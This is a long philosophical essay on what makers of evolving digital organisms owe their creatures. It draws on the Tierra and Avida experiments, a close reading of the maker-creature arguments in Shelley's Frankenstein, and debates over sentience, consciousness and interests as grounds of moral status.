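# What the makers of evolving artificial life owe to their creatures, and to the worlds those creatures inhabit

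## How digital organisms are evolved and what their maker decides

Artificial life is the study and making of systems that behave like living things, in software, machines or chemistry. One branch works with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and so can evolve. Researchers set up a digital world, a simulated environment with its own rules and resources, and let selection run in it. Variants that leave more copies become common and the others disappear. The people who set up and run the process are the makers.

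What does someone who starts a process that produces living things, or things with minds, owe, and to whom? Parents, dog breeders and zoo keepers all face some version of this question, but they didn't set the laws of nature they work under. A dog breeder picks which dogs mate but can't decide whether dogs are mortal. The maker of a digital world can decide whether its organisms die, how they get energy and how often their code changes, but doesn't directly choose which organisms evolve. Tierra and Avida, two systems with unusually full records, show fairly precisely how far the maker's control extends.

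### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") at the start of the 1990s. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described his aim as making life rather than simulating it. He counted a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, so an organism can be alive in Ray's sense without feeling or thinking.

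Tierra is a virtual computer, one that exists only as software running on a real computer. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions, and its language has 32 different instructions. Ray put a single program in the soup, an 80-instruction ancestor he had written by hand. The ancestor searches memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and executes a "divide" command, which gives the copy a processor of its own. Then it requests another block and copies itself again. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator and built nothing into it beyond the ability to copy itself.

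A few background routines turn this copying into evolution. A "slicer" gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. The length of the turn depends on the length of the organism's program, raised to a power that Ray chose. A power below one favours small organisms, a power above one favours large ones, and a power of exactly one is neutral. The system also causes mutations by flipping bits. In the background, it flips about one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and during copying it flips about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so that a command to add one adds two or nothing. Ray noted that the background flips rule out immortality, because any organism's code will decay if it stays in memory long enough.

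Most organisms never get that far, because of the "reaper". When the soup is about 80% full, the reaper starts removing organisms from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom. An organism that executes a faulty command moves up a place, unless the one ahead has made more errors, and an organism that manages one of two difficult commands can move down. The reaper "kills" an organism (the quotation marks are Ray's) by taking back its memory and processor time, but the dead code stays in the soup until something overwrites it. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that without the reaper, "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born." The soup fills quickly, with about 375 descendants of the ancestor after some 400,000 instructions. From then until the community grows more diverse, a typical organism reproduces once and dies.

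The parasites in Ray's Tierra arose from a single flipped bit, not from code he wrote. Flipping one particular bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor changes the marker for the start of the copying routine from 1 1 0 0 to 1 1 1 0, which is also the marker for the organism's end. An organism born with this error computes its own length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce on their own. But Tierra's memory protection only stops organisms from writing over one another, so they can still read and run a neighbour's code. When the 45-instruction organism calls for a copying routine, the system looks for the nearest one, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, and the neighbour's routine copies the parasite. Parasites of this sort typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

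Organisms of 79 instructions, some of them resistant to the parasites, then dominated the soup for long periods, though a parasite of 51 instructions sometimes got past the resistance. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites, which differed from the ancestor in 19 of their 80 instructions. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform population that remained, organisms of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour. Ray called these "social". Later came "cheaters", organisms of 27 instructions that sat between two social neighbours and captured the processor as control passed across. Both terms describe which program runs whose code and don't imply motives.

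Some communities died out. Two collapsed after long runs in which programs had grown roughly tenfold while Ray kept the mutation rate the same, so eventually hardly any organism could produce a working copy. A third died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate to a high level. An automatic "genebanker" saved to disk any new genotype that had copied itself faithfully, collecting more than 29,000 in several days. Ray could seed a new soup with any of them, so extinction in Tierra need not be permanent.

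### Avida

Tierra's organisms compete for processor time and memory, and no one rewards them for anything else. Avida, a later software platform, lets researchers reward particular behaviour. Avida earned its reputation outside the field through an experiment reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), which investigated how evolution can produce a complicated trait that no single mutation could supply.

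They started each population with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written ancestor, 50 instructions long. Fifteen of these instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing but provide raw material for evolution. The ancestor could reproduce but could not compute anything. Any later organism that performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits got extra energy, which made it run faster. The two easiest functions, NOT and NAND, each doubled an organism's speed. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, an organism must take in two strings and put out a third that has a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ, with all 32 digits correct. The language contains only one logical operation, and EQU needs at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The rewards multiply together, so an organism with all nine functions receives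 about 33 million times the energy of an organism of the same length with none.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though those populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When they removed the reward for just one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Simpler functions had served as parts for EQU, but no particular one was indispensable.

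They also reconstructed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but it turned out to be necessary for EQU. When the researchers reversed it in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism lost the function.

Avida, which has no reaper, puts each newborn at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it. Any organism already there dies, however efficient it was.

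### What the maker sets and what the maker leaves open

The main settings of the two systems are these, with Tierra's taken from Ray and Avida's from Lenski and colleagues.

| The maker sets | In Tierra | In Avida (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | One 80-instruction program | 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program |
| Physics | 32 instructions; a soup of 60,000; organisms may run each other's code | 26 instructions; a grid of 3,600 cells |
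| Energy | Turns on the processor, scaled by program length | Execution speed, scaled by program length and rewards |
| Mutation rate | One flipped bit per 10,000 instructions executed, and one per 1,000 to 2,500 copied | 0.0025 errors per instruction copied, plus occasional insertions and deletions |
| Rule of death | The reaper's queue, once memory is about 80% full | A newborn displaces whatever occupies its cell |
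| Rewards | None for tasks; an optional bias towards large or small organisms | Nine logic functions, worth a factor of 2 to 32 each |
| Length of run | Up to 2.86 billion instructions | 100,000 time units, or nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor |

In Tierra, Ray set the organisms' physics, the schedule on which they receive energy and the procedure for killing them. He once told the *Messenger* that, apart from the ancestor, he had predefined only "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That is true only if physics includes the energy schedule and the killing procedure, and physicists do not usually use the word that way.

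Neither Ray nor the Avida group wrote the organisms' traits and histories, and neither could have picked them in advance. Repeated runs provide the best evidence. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992), Ray started Tierra several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. Organisms shrank in every run, but one run settled at a length of 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30, and they shrank no further however long he left them going. He had expected about 75, as he recalled in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*. In Avida, the lineages that reached EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, and many different mutations served as the last one.

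Makers also make many outcomes more likely without fixing them. Nobody designed EQU into any organism, yet changing the reward scheme raised the number of populations that evolved it from none in 50 to 23 in 50. In Ray's 1992 trials of eight mutation rates, communities often died out at the two highest, where mutation struck every organism or every second organism in each generation. Among the rates that carried no risk of collapse, organisms shrank fastest when mutation struck a quarter of them. At somewhat lower rates, more kinds of organism coexisted, and for longer. A maker who knows these results and picks a mutation rate is therefore also choosing a rough chance of extinction.

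The maker of a digital world also decides what its inhabitants can do to each other. Ray did not write the parasites or choose when they would appear, but he did decide that organisms could run one another's code. Without that permission, the flipped bit at instruction 42 would have produced only a sterile fragment.

### Digital evolution in 2025 and 2026

Makers of the newest systems no longer have to design a founding organism, because they can start from random code. Self-copying programs had arisen this way before, in the 1990s and again in 2024, but they did nothing except copy. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, filled a world with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and gave those that could evaluate a polynomial (an expression such as *x*² + 3) more chances to interact with others. Copying evolved,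 and then programs that both copied themselves and evaluated polynomials, up to cubics and, in an enlarged version, the sixth degree. Some programs came to run differently when the system was testing them than when they were reproducing, which saved energy. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added a command that takes energy from a neighbour and wastes a fifth of it. Programs that evolved copying from scratch mostly stopped using the command, although they still reproduced by overwriting their neighbours. Experiments have also grown larger. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) deals with reconstructing family trees from experiments on processors as large as a whole silicon wafer. Cicala and colleagues list their system's limits as the 32-byte ceiling, the narrow range of tasks and the absence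 of any means for programs to solve a task together. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that systems in the line of Tierra and Avida generally lack a way for organisms to form lasting partnerships that become new kinds of organism.

A maker who starts evolution from noise still decides many of the conditions. Jha and colleagues gave every program 24 units of energy per round, deducted one unit per instruction, capped stored energy at 255 units and fixed the mutation rate. They also chose to allow stealing and set how much of the stolen energy would be lost.

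### Who could be owed anything

Nothing so far shows that a maker owes anyone anything, which depends mostly on moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, not only for the sake of others. A microscope has none, so smashing a borrowed one wrongs only its owner. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) call moral status intrinsic moral considerability and argue that artificial life might come to have it under some conditions. Their claim is about systems that people may build later.

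Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is a less demanding condition than self-awareness. *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, a paper by Thiel, Bergmann and Grey from the early 2000s, gives the example of a cane toad. One can object to tormenting the toad without supposing that it has any concept of itself.

A being's interests are the things whose satisfaction makes its existence go better for it. Sentient beings, for example, have an interest in avoiding pain. People disagree about whether anything can have interests without sentience. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel observe that sunlight and water are in some sense good for a plant, and being eaten is bad for it, even if the plant feels nothing. If that is enough for interests, an organism in Tierra might have an interest in processor time. Otherwise, Tierra's programs have no interests, even though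 some persist and others do not.

A special duty is one that a person owes because of a particular relationship, beyond what any stranger would owe. Parents, for example, must feed their own children but not everyone else's. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that makers may relate to their creations somewhat as parents relate to children or owners to pets. That suggestion applies only if the creations already have moral status, since a parent's duty is owed to someone.

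Ray, Lenski's group and the teams of 2026 all report on digital organisms copying, computing and dying out, and nothing in their results suggests that any organism felt anything. Tierra's ancestor is a list of 80 instructions, more than half of which only mark places in the code. Thiel and colleagues allowed that inquiry might find no compelling reason yet to treat such programs as moral subjects. In that case, they recommended a "watching brief", in which ethicists and researchers would review the field together from time to time. Most of the argument about makers' duties therefore concerns creatures that nobody has made, with minds that evolution in a computer might or might not be able to produce.

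A maker's duties could concern three different things, and these duties can conflict. The most obvious of the three is the creatures themselves. If some future digital organism were sentient, its maker might owe it protection from needless suffering. Thiel and colleagues extend this idea to the care researchers take when they first set up the creatures' realm. On that view, the settings in the table are open to moral criticism before the first organism has run, provided the maker can expect organisms with moral status to live under them.

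The digital world itself might also deserve moral consideration. Some environmental philosophers hold that an ecosystem can matter for its own sake, apart from the animals in it, and Witkowski and Schwitzgebel count artificial ecosystems among the possible candidates. A duty to the world would sometimes conflict with a duty to its inhabitants. Ray once started a community with 20 sizes of organism, none of them parasites, and ran it with mutation switched off until only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he started the same community again with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite. A maker who cared about the richness of the world would have had a reason to add the parasite, but if the hosts had been able to suffer from the competition, concern for them might have been a reason to keep it out.

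Lastly, makers have duties to outsiders, the people, animals and ecosystems beyond the digital world that its inhabitants might affect. These duties do not depend on whether any digital organism has moral status, because a program that feels nothing can still do damage. Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer partly because organisms evolving in the code of real machines might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He later planned, however, a "digital reserve" for his organisms across a network of volunteers' computers, as a magazine of the California Academy of Sciences reported.

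## What Frankenstein's creature claims and what its maker answers

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*, a maker and his creature argue face to face about what they owe each other. Shelley published the novel in 1818 and revised it in 1831, adding an introduction in which she called the book her "hideous progeny". Teachers still use it to discuss responsibility in science, and *Womb and Doom* (Briggle, 2018) reviews an MIT Press edition annotated for scientists and engineers.

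In the 1818 text, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Victor Frankenstein is a student from Geneva who discovers how to bring dead matter to life. He builds a creature from material found in charnel houses, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, and never names it. The creature feels cold and loneliness, learns to speak and read, and eventually pleads its case. Readers can tell that it is sentient, which would be harder to establish for a digital organism. Its moral status is hardly in doubt within the story, so the creature and Frankenstein argue about duty.

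### Victor's flight

Victor first wonders whether to make a being like himself or a simpler one, and chooses the harder task because his success has excited him. He makes the creature about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down. While he works, he thinks about what his creatures will owe him, imagining that a new species will bless him as its source and that no father could deserve a child's gratitude so completely. He promises himself exercise and amusement once the work is finished, but makes no plan for the creature.

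The creature opens its eyes one night in November. Victor had chosen its features for their beauty, but now they disgust him, and he runs to his bedroom. The creature follows, lifts the bed curtain, tries to speak and holds out a hand. Victor escapes to the courtyard and in the morning walks away through the town. When he comes back with his friend Henry Clerval and finds the rooms empty, he claps his hands for joy. A fever then keeps him in bed for months, and after he recovers he does not look for the creature.

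Victor reports his horror but offers no argument for leaving. The creature could suffer and could not yet look after itself. Victor had deliberately brought it into that condition, and nobody else knew it existed. Someone who knowingly creates a helpless being, and is the only person in a position to help it, must either help it or find someone who will. Victor therefore wronged the creature by leaving.

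Shelley gives plenty of evidence for the first premise. The creature, full-grown but as ignorant as a newborn, later remembers being unable to tell its senses apart, sitting down in the forest to weep from cold, and burning its hand because it did not know what fire was. Panic might excuse Victor's first hour, but he stayed away for most of two years. The argument also doesn't rely on anything the creature did later, since the wrong was complete before the creature had harmed anyone.

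### The demand on the glacier

The creature spends its first winter in a hovel beside the cottage of a poor family, the De Laceys. It watches them through a crack and learns their language. When it realises that stealing their food leaves them hungry, it stops and gathers firewood for them at night. Eventually it shows itself, and the son, Felix, drives it away. The family leaves and the creature burns down the empty cottage. Later it pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man who sees them together shoots it. Near Geneva it seizes Victor's young brother William, not knowing who he is, and hopes to bring him up as a friend. When it learns that he is a Frankenstein, it strangles him. The creature plants evidence on Justine Moritz, a family servant, and a court has her executed for the murder.

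Victor meets the creature that August on a glacier above Chamonix. Its case runs like this:

1. Victor made it, and a maker owes his creature justice, and even affection.
2. Victor drove it away when it had done nothing wrong.
3. It was good until misery made it wicked, and happiness would make it good again.
4. So Victor should do his duty towards it, and in return it will do its duty towards him and everyone else.

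The first premise asserts a special duty, since the creature tells Victor that other people "owe me nothing". The creature offers no general theory of a maker's obligations to explain why making something should create such a duty, but it does choose words that Victor will recognise. An editorial note from the University of Pennsylvania observes that they are the habitual language of Victor's father, who once warned his son that a gap in Victor's letters would prove that he was neglecting his other duties too.

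The second premise is true of the night in November. The third is a claim about causes, and the creature, its only witness, gives an account that supports it only in part. The creature lived peacefully for months after Victor deserted it, and says it first felt hatred and a wish for revenge when the De Laceys left. Victor's desertion exposed it to other people's cruelty, but that cruelty did much of the damage.

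The creature's conclusion combines a claim with a bargain, and the bargain is much weaker. The creature says it will kill Victor's remaining friends if he refuses. But those friends never deserted it, and its duty not to kill them can't depend on how Victor behaves. Even without the threat, the first two premises still support a claim against Victor.

Victor first replies that there can be no community between them because they are enemies. But on the walk across the ice, he feels for the first time what a creator's duties are, and decides that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining of its wickedness.

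### The companion

In a hut on the mountain the creature says what it wants, which is a female of its own kind. It demands her "as a right which you must not refuse". Its reasons are these:

1. It cannot be happy or good without the company of an equal.
2. Human beings all shun it, so the equal must be another creature like itself.
3. Only Victor can make one, and he owes his creature whatever happiness he can give.
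4. The pair would go to the wilds of South America and harm nobody.
5. So Victor must make her.

Victor objects that the creature will long for human kindness, return to seek it, meet with hatred again and then have an accomplice. But he accepts the third premise almost unchanged and concludes that justice to both the creature and humanity requires him to agree, on the condition that the creature swears to leave Europe and stay away from people.

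He sets to work in a hut on one of the remotest Orkney islands. With the female well advanced, he thinks again, and reasons as follows:

1. She will think for herself, may turn out far worse than the first creature, and has not promised anything.
2. The two may loathe each other, or she may desert him and leave him angrier than before.
3. If they do get on, they will have children, and their descendants may endanger the whole human race.
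4. Victor has no right to buy his own safety at the expense of every later generation.
5. So he must break his promise.

He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

Victor's argument depends mostly on the third premise. The harm he fears would be enormous and hard to reverse, and it would fall on people who had no say. But he assumes that the children would be "devils", although the creature had persuaded him in the Alps that misery, not birth, had made it wicked. He also never considers building the female so that she can't have children.

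A better argument against making a companion for the creature is that Victor would be making a thinking being for somebody else's comfort and sending her into permanent exile. He comes close to this argument when he notices that she might refuse to honour "a compact made before her creation", but he treats her possible refusal only as a danger and doesn't ask what he would owe her. She could make the same complaint as Adam in the lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* on Shelley's title page, where he asks God whether he ever requested to be made.

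Even if Victor was right to stop, he had made a promise, and the creature had followed him from Switzerland to Scotland relying on it. He might have owed the creature some other help in place of the companion. He offers it nothing and calls it a devil. The creature kills Clerval, and then Victor's wife, Elizabeth, on their wedding night.

### The deathbed

Victor pursues the creature to the Arctic and dies on the ship of Robert Walton, the explorer who narrates the novel's opening and close. Shortly before his death he reviews his conduct. His argument is brief:

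1. He made a rational creature, and so was bound to secure its happiness as far as he could.
2. He also had duties to his "fellow-creatures", by which he means human beings.
3. Those duties had the greater claim because more happiness and misery depended on them.
4. So he was right to refuse the companion.

The editors of Romantic Circles remark that this is the only time Victor admits a duty to the creature without anyone prompting him. In the 1831 edition Shelley changed "my fellow-creatures" to "the beings of my own species", which makes it sound as if he were favouring his own kind. In both versions, however, his stated reason is the amount of happiness at stake. If that is what matters, the happiness of the creature's descendants should count as well, and there might have been a great many of them. Victor counts only the harm that they might do. (How a maker should weigh creatures against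 outsiders is a larger question than he has time for.)

He says that he does not find his past conduct "blameable", but his argument defends only what he did in Orkney. He did not need to run away in Ingolstadt to keep anyone safe, so by his own first premise he failed in his duty there.

After Victor dies, Walton finds the creature standing over the body and tries to remember his "duties with regard to this destroyer". A second University of Pennsylvania note interprets this as Walton asking what he owes the creature, and adds that no other character ever supposed it was owed anything. Victor's words on the glacier and on his deathbed contradict the claim about other characters. The interpretation of Walton is doubtful too, because the duty he goes on to mention is to carry out his friend's dying wish and kill the creature.

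### Whether the murders cancel the claim

Victor gives two incompatible accounts of how the murders affected his obligation to the creature. On the glacier he talks as if they had ended it. On his deathbed he says that the obligation existed but a heavier one outweighed it. If the murders ended the obligation, Victor owed the creature nothing more, but if other duties outweighed it, he still had to do whatever part of it he could do safely and acknowledge what he had left undone.

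People who kill lose some claims, at least for a time. Victor had good reason to distrust the creature's oath and to refuse it an accomplice. But he had deserted it long before it killed anyone, and its later crimes do not undo that wrong. The parents of a murderer may have to call the police, but they still have duties to their child.

The creature's last speech to Walton is more careful than anything Victor says. The creature asks whether there was no injustice in the way people treated it, but it also calls itself a wretch who has "murdered the lovely and the helpless" and says that it hates itself more than Walton can. It blames Felix and the man who shot it, so it no longer believes that only its maker owed it anything. The murders limited what Victor could safely give the creature, but they don't affect whether he wronged it at the start.

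### Whether the wrong was making it or leaving it

In *Love Your Monsters*, the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour (2012) argues that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it. He uses the story as a parable for environmental politics. He thinks that people who respond to ecological damage by vowing to invent and interfere less are repeating Victor's flight. In his view, they should go on caring for their technologies as parents go on educating a child. He interprets the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on a danger before scientists are certain of it, as a demand that innovators follow through on the unexpected consequences of their work, not that they stop innovating. Latour (2015) repeats that the creature became wicked because its maker had abandoned it, but this leaves out the De Laceys.

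Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, replies that the novel would need a different plot to serve Latour's purpose. In Hamilton's version, Victor is only a nervous assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry professor, Waldman, who glories in the creature instead of running away. If powerful technologies usually come from people like this Waldman, then desertion is not their makers' typical fault, and telling them to love their creations will not restrain them.

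Victor committed two separate wrongs: he made his creature carelessly, and he abandoned it. If he had stayed, the creature would have had a home and a teacher, but it would still have been eight feet tall and frightening to strangers, partly because he had made it in a hurry. If he had instead taken more care, made a creature of ordinary size and looks, and then run away, strangers might have treated it better, but he would still have abandoned a newborn.

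It is harder to say whether making the creature would have been wrong even with great care. The creature itself wavers. It curses whatever caused it to exist and plans to burn its own body so that nobody can use the remains to create another like it, yet on the glacier it says that life is dear to it, even as "an accumulation of anguish". A complaint about being made also faces the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it. The complaint about its size may face the same problem, since a smaller creature built from different parts might have been somebody else. The complaint about abandonment avoids it, because the creature already existed when Victor ran and he could have treated it better. Latour is therefore right that the abandonment is the clearer wrong, but this does not show that making the creature was innocent.

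### A technology or a child

The political theorist Langdon Winner read the novel similarly decades before Latour, in the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He calls Victor's behaviour a flight from responsibility and says the novel is about things people create without "a context of sufficient care". Victor first believes his work will be perfect and later that it is a disaster nobody can mend, and both beliefs spare him the labour of putting it right. Winner thinks modern societies treat technology in much the same way. Part of a device's appeal is that people can enjoy what it does without understanding it, so they naturally forget about it.

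Winner is too kind to the creature when he says that it caused William's death unintentionally. In Shelley's text, the creature does grasp the boy's throat to silence him, but it has just told him that he will be its first victim, and it claps its hands in triumph over the body.

Winner and Latour both want makers to look after what they make, but they disagree about how much that care can fix. Winner argues that the decision to use a technology at all usually matters far more than how people use it. On that view, a promise of later care is a poor reason to go ahead. Latour distrusts appeals to hold back and puts his hopes in later care.

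In *Frankenstein and the Rights of the Child*, the political scientist Eileen Hunt Botting reads the creature as a child rather than a symbol of technology. She argues that every child, however and by whomever it was made, has a right to share love with a parent or a suitable substitute, and that the creature is claiming this right. She compares it to real children who are stateless, who have disabilities such as a cleft palate, or whose genes people have modified. She thinks such children have a right to recognition and love from a whole community, including its laws, so the duty doesn't fall on parents alone.

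The sentence Botting relies on is the creature's demand for a mate, so finding a child's right to a parent in it takes some interpretation. The speech on the glacier gives her better support, because there the creature asks for Victor's own affection. A more serious objection is that nobody can love on command. Victor tries to pity the creature, but his heart sickens when he looks at it. Botting's mention of a substitute helps answer this objection, and so does Victor's reasoning that because he cannot sympathise with the creature, he has no right to withhold the happiness he can still give. So a maker who can't love a creature may still owe it practical help, or someone else's company.

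Botting's *Artificial life after Frankenstein* (2021) extends the question to artificial creatures in general, including learning machines and genetically modified organisms, and ends with a chapter on their "rights and duties". According to the review in Publishers Weekly, Botting traces the violence of Frankenstein's creature to abandonment, as Latour does.

The deeper disagreement is about whom the maker wrongs. Botting thinks Victor wrongs the creature. Latour and Winner use the creature to stand for technologies such as aircraft and power stations, which feel nothing, so any duty to look after them is owed to the people and places they affect. A maker of today's digital organisms could have that kind of duty too, but would owe duties to the organisms themselves only if they had moral status.

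### One creature and a lineage

Victor builds one adult by hand and chooses its limbs, height and face. Ray also wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, but he wrote none of the hundreds of descendants that soon filled the soup. If such short-lived organisms had minds, their maker could not care for each of them as Victor could have cared for his creature, so it would be hard to expect from him what Botting asks of a parent. The maker could still be responsible for the conditions in which they all lived.

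Evolved organisms would also have different complaints. Shelley's creature suffers above all from being the only one of its kind, while evolved organisms would have relatives from the second generation on. They might suffer instead from parasites, a shortage of processor time and the reaper, and they might have no way to say so. Shelley's creature speaks or writes for about a third of the book, by Winner's estimate, and Victor admits his duty only after it has talked to him. If evolved organisms could suffer but not speak, their maker would have to look for signs of suffering without waiting for a complaint.

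Experimenters routinely leave an evolutionary run alone to see what selection produces without their help. This is good method if the organisms feel nothing. If they could suffer, the closest thing to Victor's abandonment of his creature would be starting the run with no way to notice suffering and no plan for dealing with it.

The scene closest to artificial life is therefore the one in Orkney, where Victor has to decide whether to let a population begin. He is choosing every part of the female, but he doesn't know what her character will be, and he knows even less about her descendants. He has months to think before anything can breed. Tierra's ancestor began copying itself as soon as the run started, so Ray had to do any such thinking beforehand.

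## What could make an evolved organism matter for its own sake

If organisms cannot argue for themselves, as Frankenstein's creature does, their maker needs another way to judge whether they have moral status. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being that status. The main candidates are sentience, consciousness even without pleasure or pain, interests even without consciousness, being alive, and recognition by others.

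These grounds give different results for different organisms. One test case is the Tierra parasite, an existing 45-instruction program that reproduces by running a neighbour's copying routine. The other two are imagined. One is a digital crab, which finds food, avoids damage and learns about as much as a real crab. The other is a speaker, a digital being whose population has evolved language and who grieves when its companions die.

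| Ground | Tierra parasite (existing) | Digital crab (imagined) | Speaker (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | No sign of it | Matters if it can feel pain | Matters |
| Consciousness without pleasure or pain | No sign of it | Probably too little by itself | Would matter even without its grief |
| Interests without consciousness | Only if functions create interests | Perhaps, if it wants things | Would matter even if its wants were unconscious |
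| Being alive | Matters if software can be alive | Same as the parasite | Same as the parasite |
| Social recognition | Matters if people accept it | Same as the parasite | Same, but it could argue its own case |

### Sentience

Sentience is the least disputed of these grounds. Pain is bad for the creature that feels it, whatever the creature is made of and whatever anyone else wants from it. Nothing in the Tierra parasite looks like pain. Its processor executes a short list of instructions, and when a hyper-parasite captures that processor, nothing in the parasite's code detects the change.

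Research on real crabs is the best guide to whether the digital crab could matter for its own sake. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews several recent books on which beings might matter, including Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" when the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is also rich enough to show what might harm it. His list includes all adult vertebrates and insects, octopuses, crabs, lobsters, and any AI system with certain computational features that some theories associate with consciousness.

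Birch relies heavily on trade-offs as evidence of sentience. Hermit crabs given electric shocks inside their shells weigh the voltage against the quality of the shell before they leave. Birch infers that a crab somehow represents the value of what it would lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that such weighing may be unconscious. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, and people constantly adjust their bodies to stay upright, mostly without being aware of it.

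This doubt is more serious for a digital crab than for a real one. Selection would favour an organism that weighed damage against food whether or not it felt anything. That is true of real crabs too, but they share ancestors and nerve cells with animals that feel pain. Birch also relies on anatomy, such as a brain region called the central complex that all adult insects have. A program has no such region, so its maker would have to look in the code for an organisation that could support consciousness, and theories of consciousness disagree about what that is. Some programs that researchers evolved in 2026 ran differently under test than when reproducing, but Birch thinks flexible behaviour is too common in nature to count for much.

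The example describes the speaker as able to grieve, so it is sentient and matters for its own sake. Schwitzgebel (2023) goes further in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*. He assumes that any AI with the full human range of conscious experience, including anguish when those it loves die, is a person with the same moral standing as a human being, whatever its origin or inner construction.

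A real maker would have only the speaker's words and behaviour to go on. Chatbots learn to write about grief from human writing, so what they write is poor evidence that they feel it. Talk of grief would be much better evidence if it came from a speaker whose ancestors had never encountered human language and whose people had invented their own word for loss. It still wouldn't be proof, because talking about loss might help a group survive even if nobody in it felt anything.

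### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

A being might have experiences that never feel good or bad. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a version of Spock, from *Star Trek*, who perceives, reasons and makes decisions consciously but feels no pleasure or pain. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think such a being would arguably have some moral status, and they note that people might one day design or grow systems like it. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, agreed in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying it would surely be wrong to kill millions of these beings to give a hamster a treat.

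But consciousness seems to explain little of why Spock matters. The philosopher John Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, argues that an artificial being that experienced only colours would have no moral status, because no colour would make its life go better or worse. Mogensen is inclined to say the same of an animal fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. Spock, unlike these beings, has plans and values. Mogensen suggests that autonomy, the capacity to direct one's life by rational reflection, might give a being moral status even if nothing could benefit or harm it.

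If that is right, a digital crab that saw its surroundings but never minded anything would gain little from being conscious. An organism that could speak but had lost every feeling would be in a different position, because it could still make plans and object when its maker proposed to erase it.

### Wanting without consciousness

Mogensen also discussed an argument that leaves consciousness out:

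1. Anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves some moral concern.
2. A being benefits when it gets what it wants, and suffers harm when it does not.
3. Some beings may be able to want things without being conscious.
4. So some beings may deserve moral concern without being conscious.

Mogensen does not quite accept the argument as it stands, because its force depends on what wanting is. Mogensen prefers the view that the wants that matter for welfare involve an emotion or something like one. On a thinner view, wanting something is just being motivated to do what one believes will bring it about, and many philosophers think companies want things in this sense. But someone who goes to a boring meeting out of duty is motivated to go and still doesn't want to.

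He is unsure whether emotions can be unconscious. A driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour may concentrate so hard on stopping that they realise only afterwards, from their fingernail marks in the wheel, that they were terrified. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that this driver is normally conscious. The example therefore does not show that a being with no consciousness at all could be afraid.

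The parasite doesn't qualify even on the thin view, because it has no beliefs. A digital crab that kept track of where food was and acted on that information might qualify. On the fuller view, the crab's body could matter, because many theories connect emotion with awareness of changes in one's own body. This is one reason Mogensen doubts that today's chatbots have emotions. If a simulated body is enough, an evolved animal that monitored its own energy and injuries would be a better candidate for having emotions than a chatbot. Mogensen adds that the interests of a being without consciousness might count for much less than those of a conscious one.

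### The argument from function

In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi examines the usual defence of the idea that plants have interests even if they feel nothing. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing has moral status, say that a tree's parts have functions. On their view, roots are for absorbing water, so whatever helps them absorb it is good for the tree.

Many philosophers of biology explain purposes in nature without a designer. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts are common today because pumping, unlike the noise, helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is the function.

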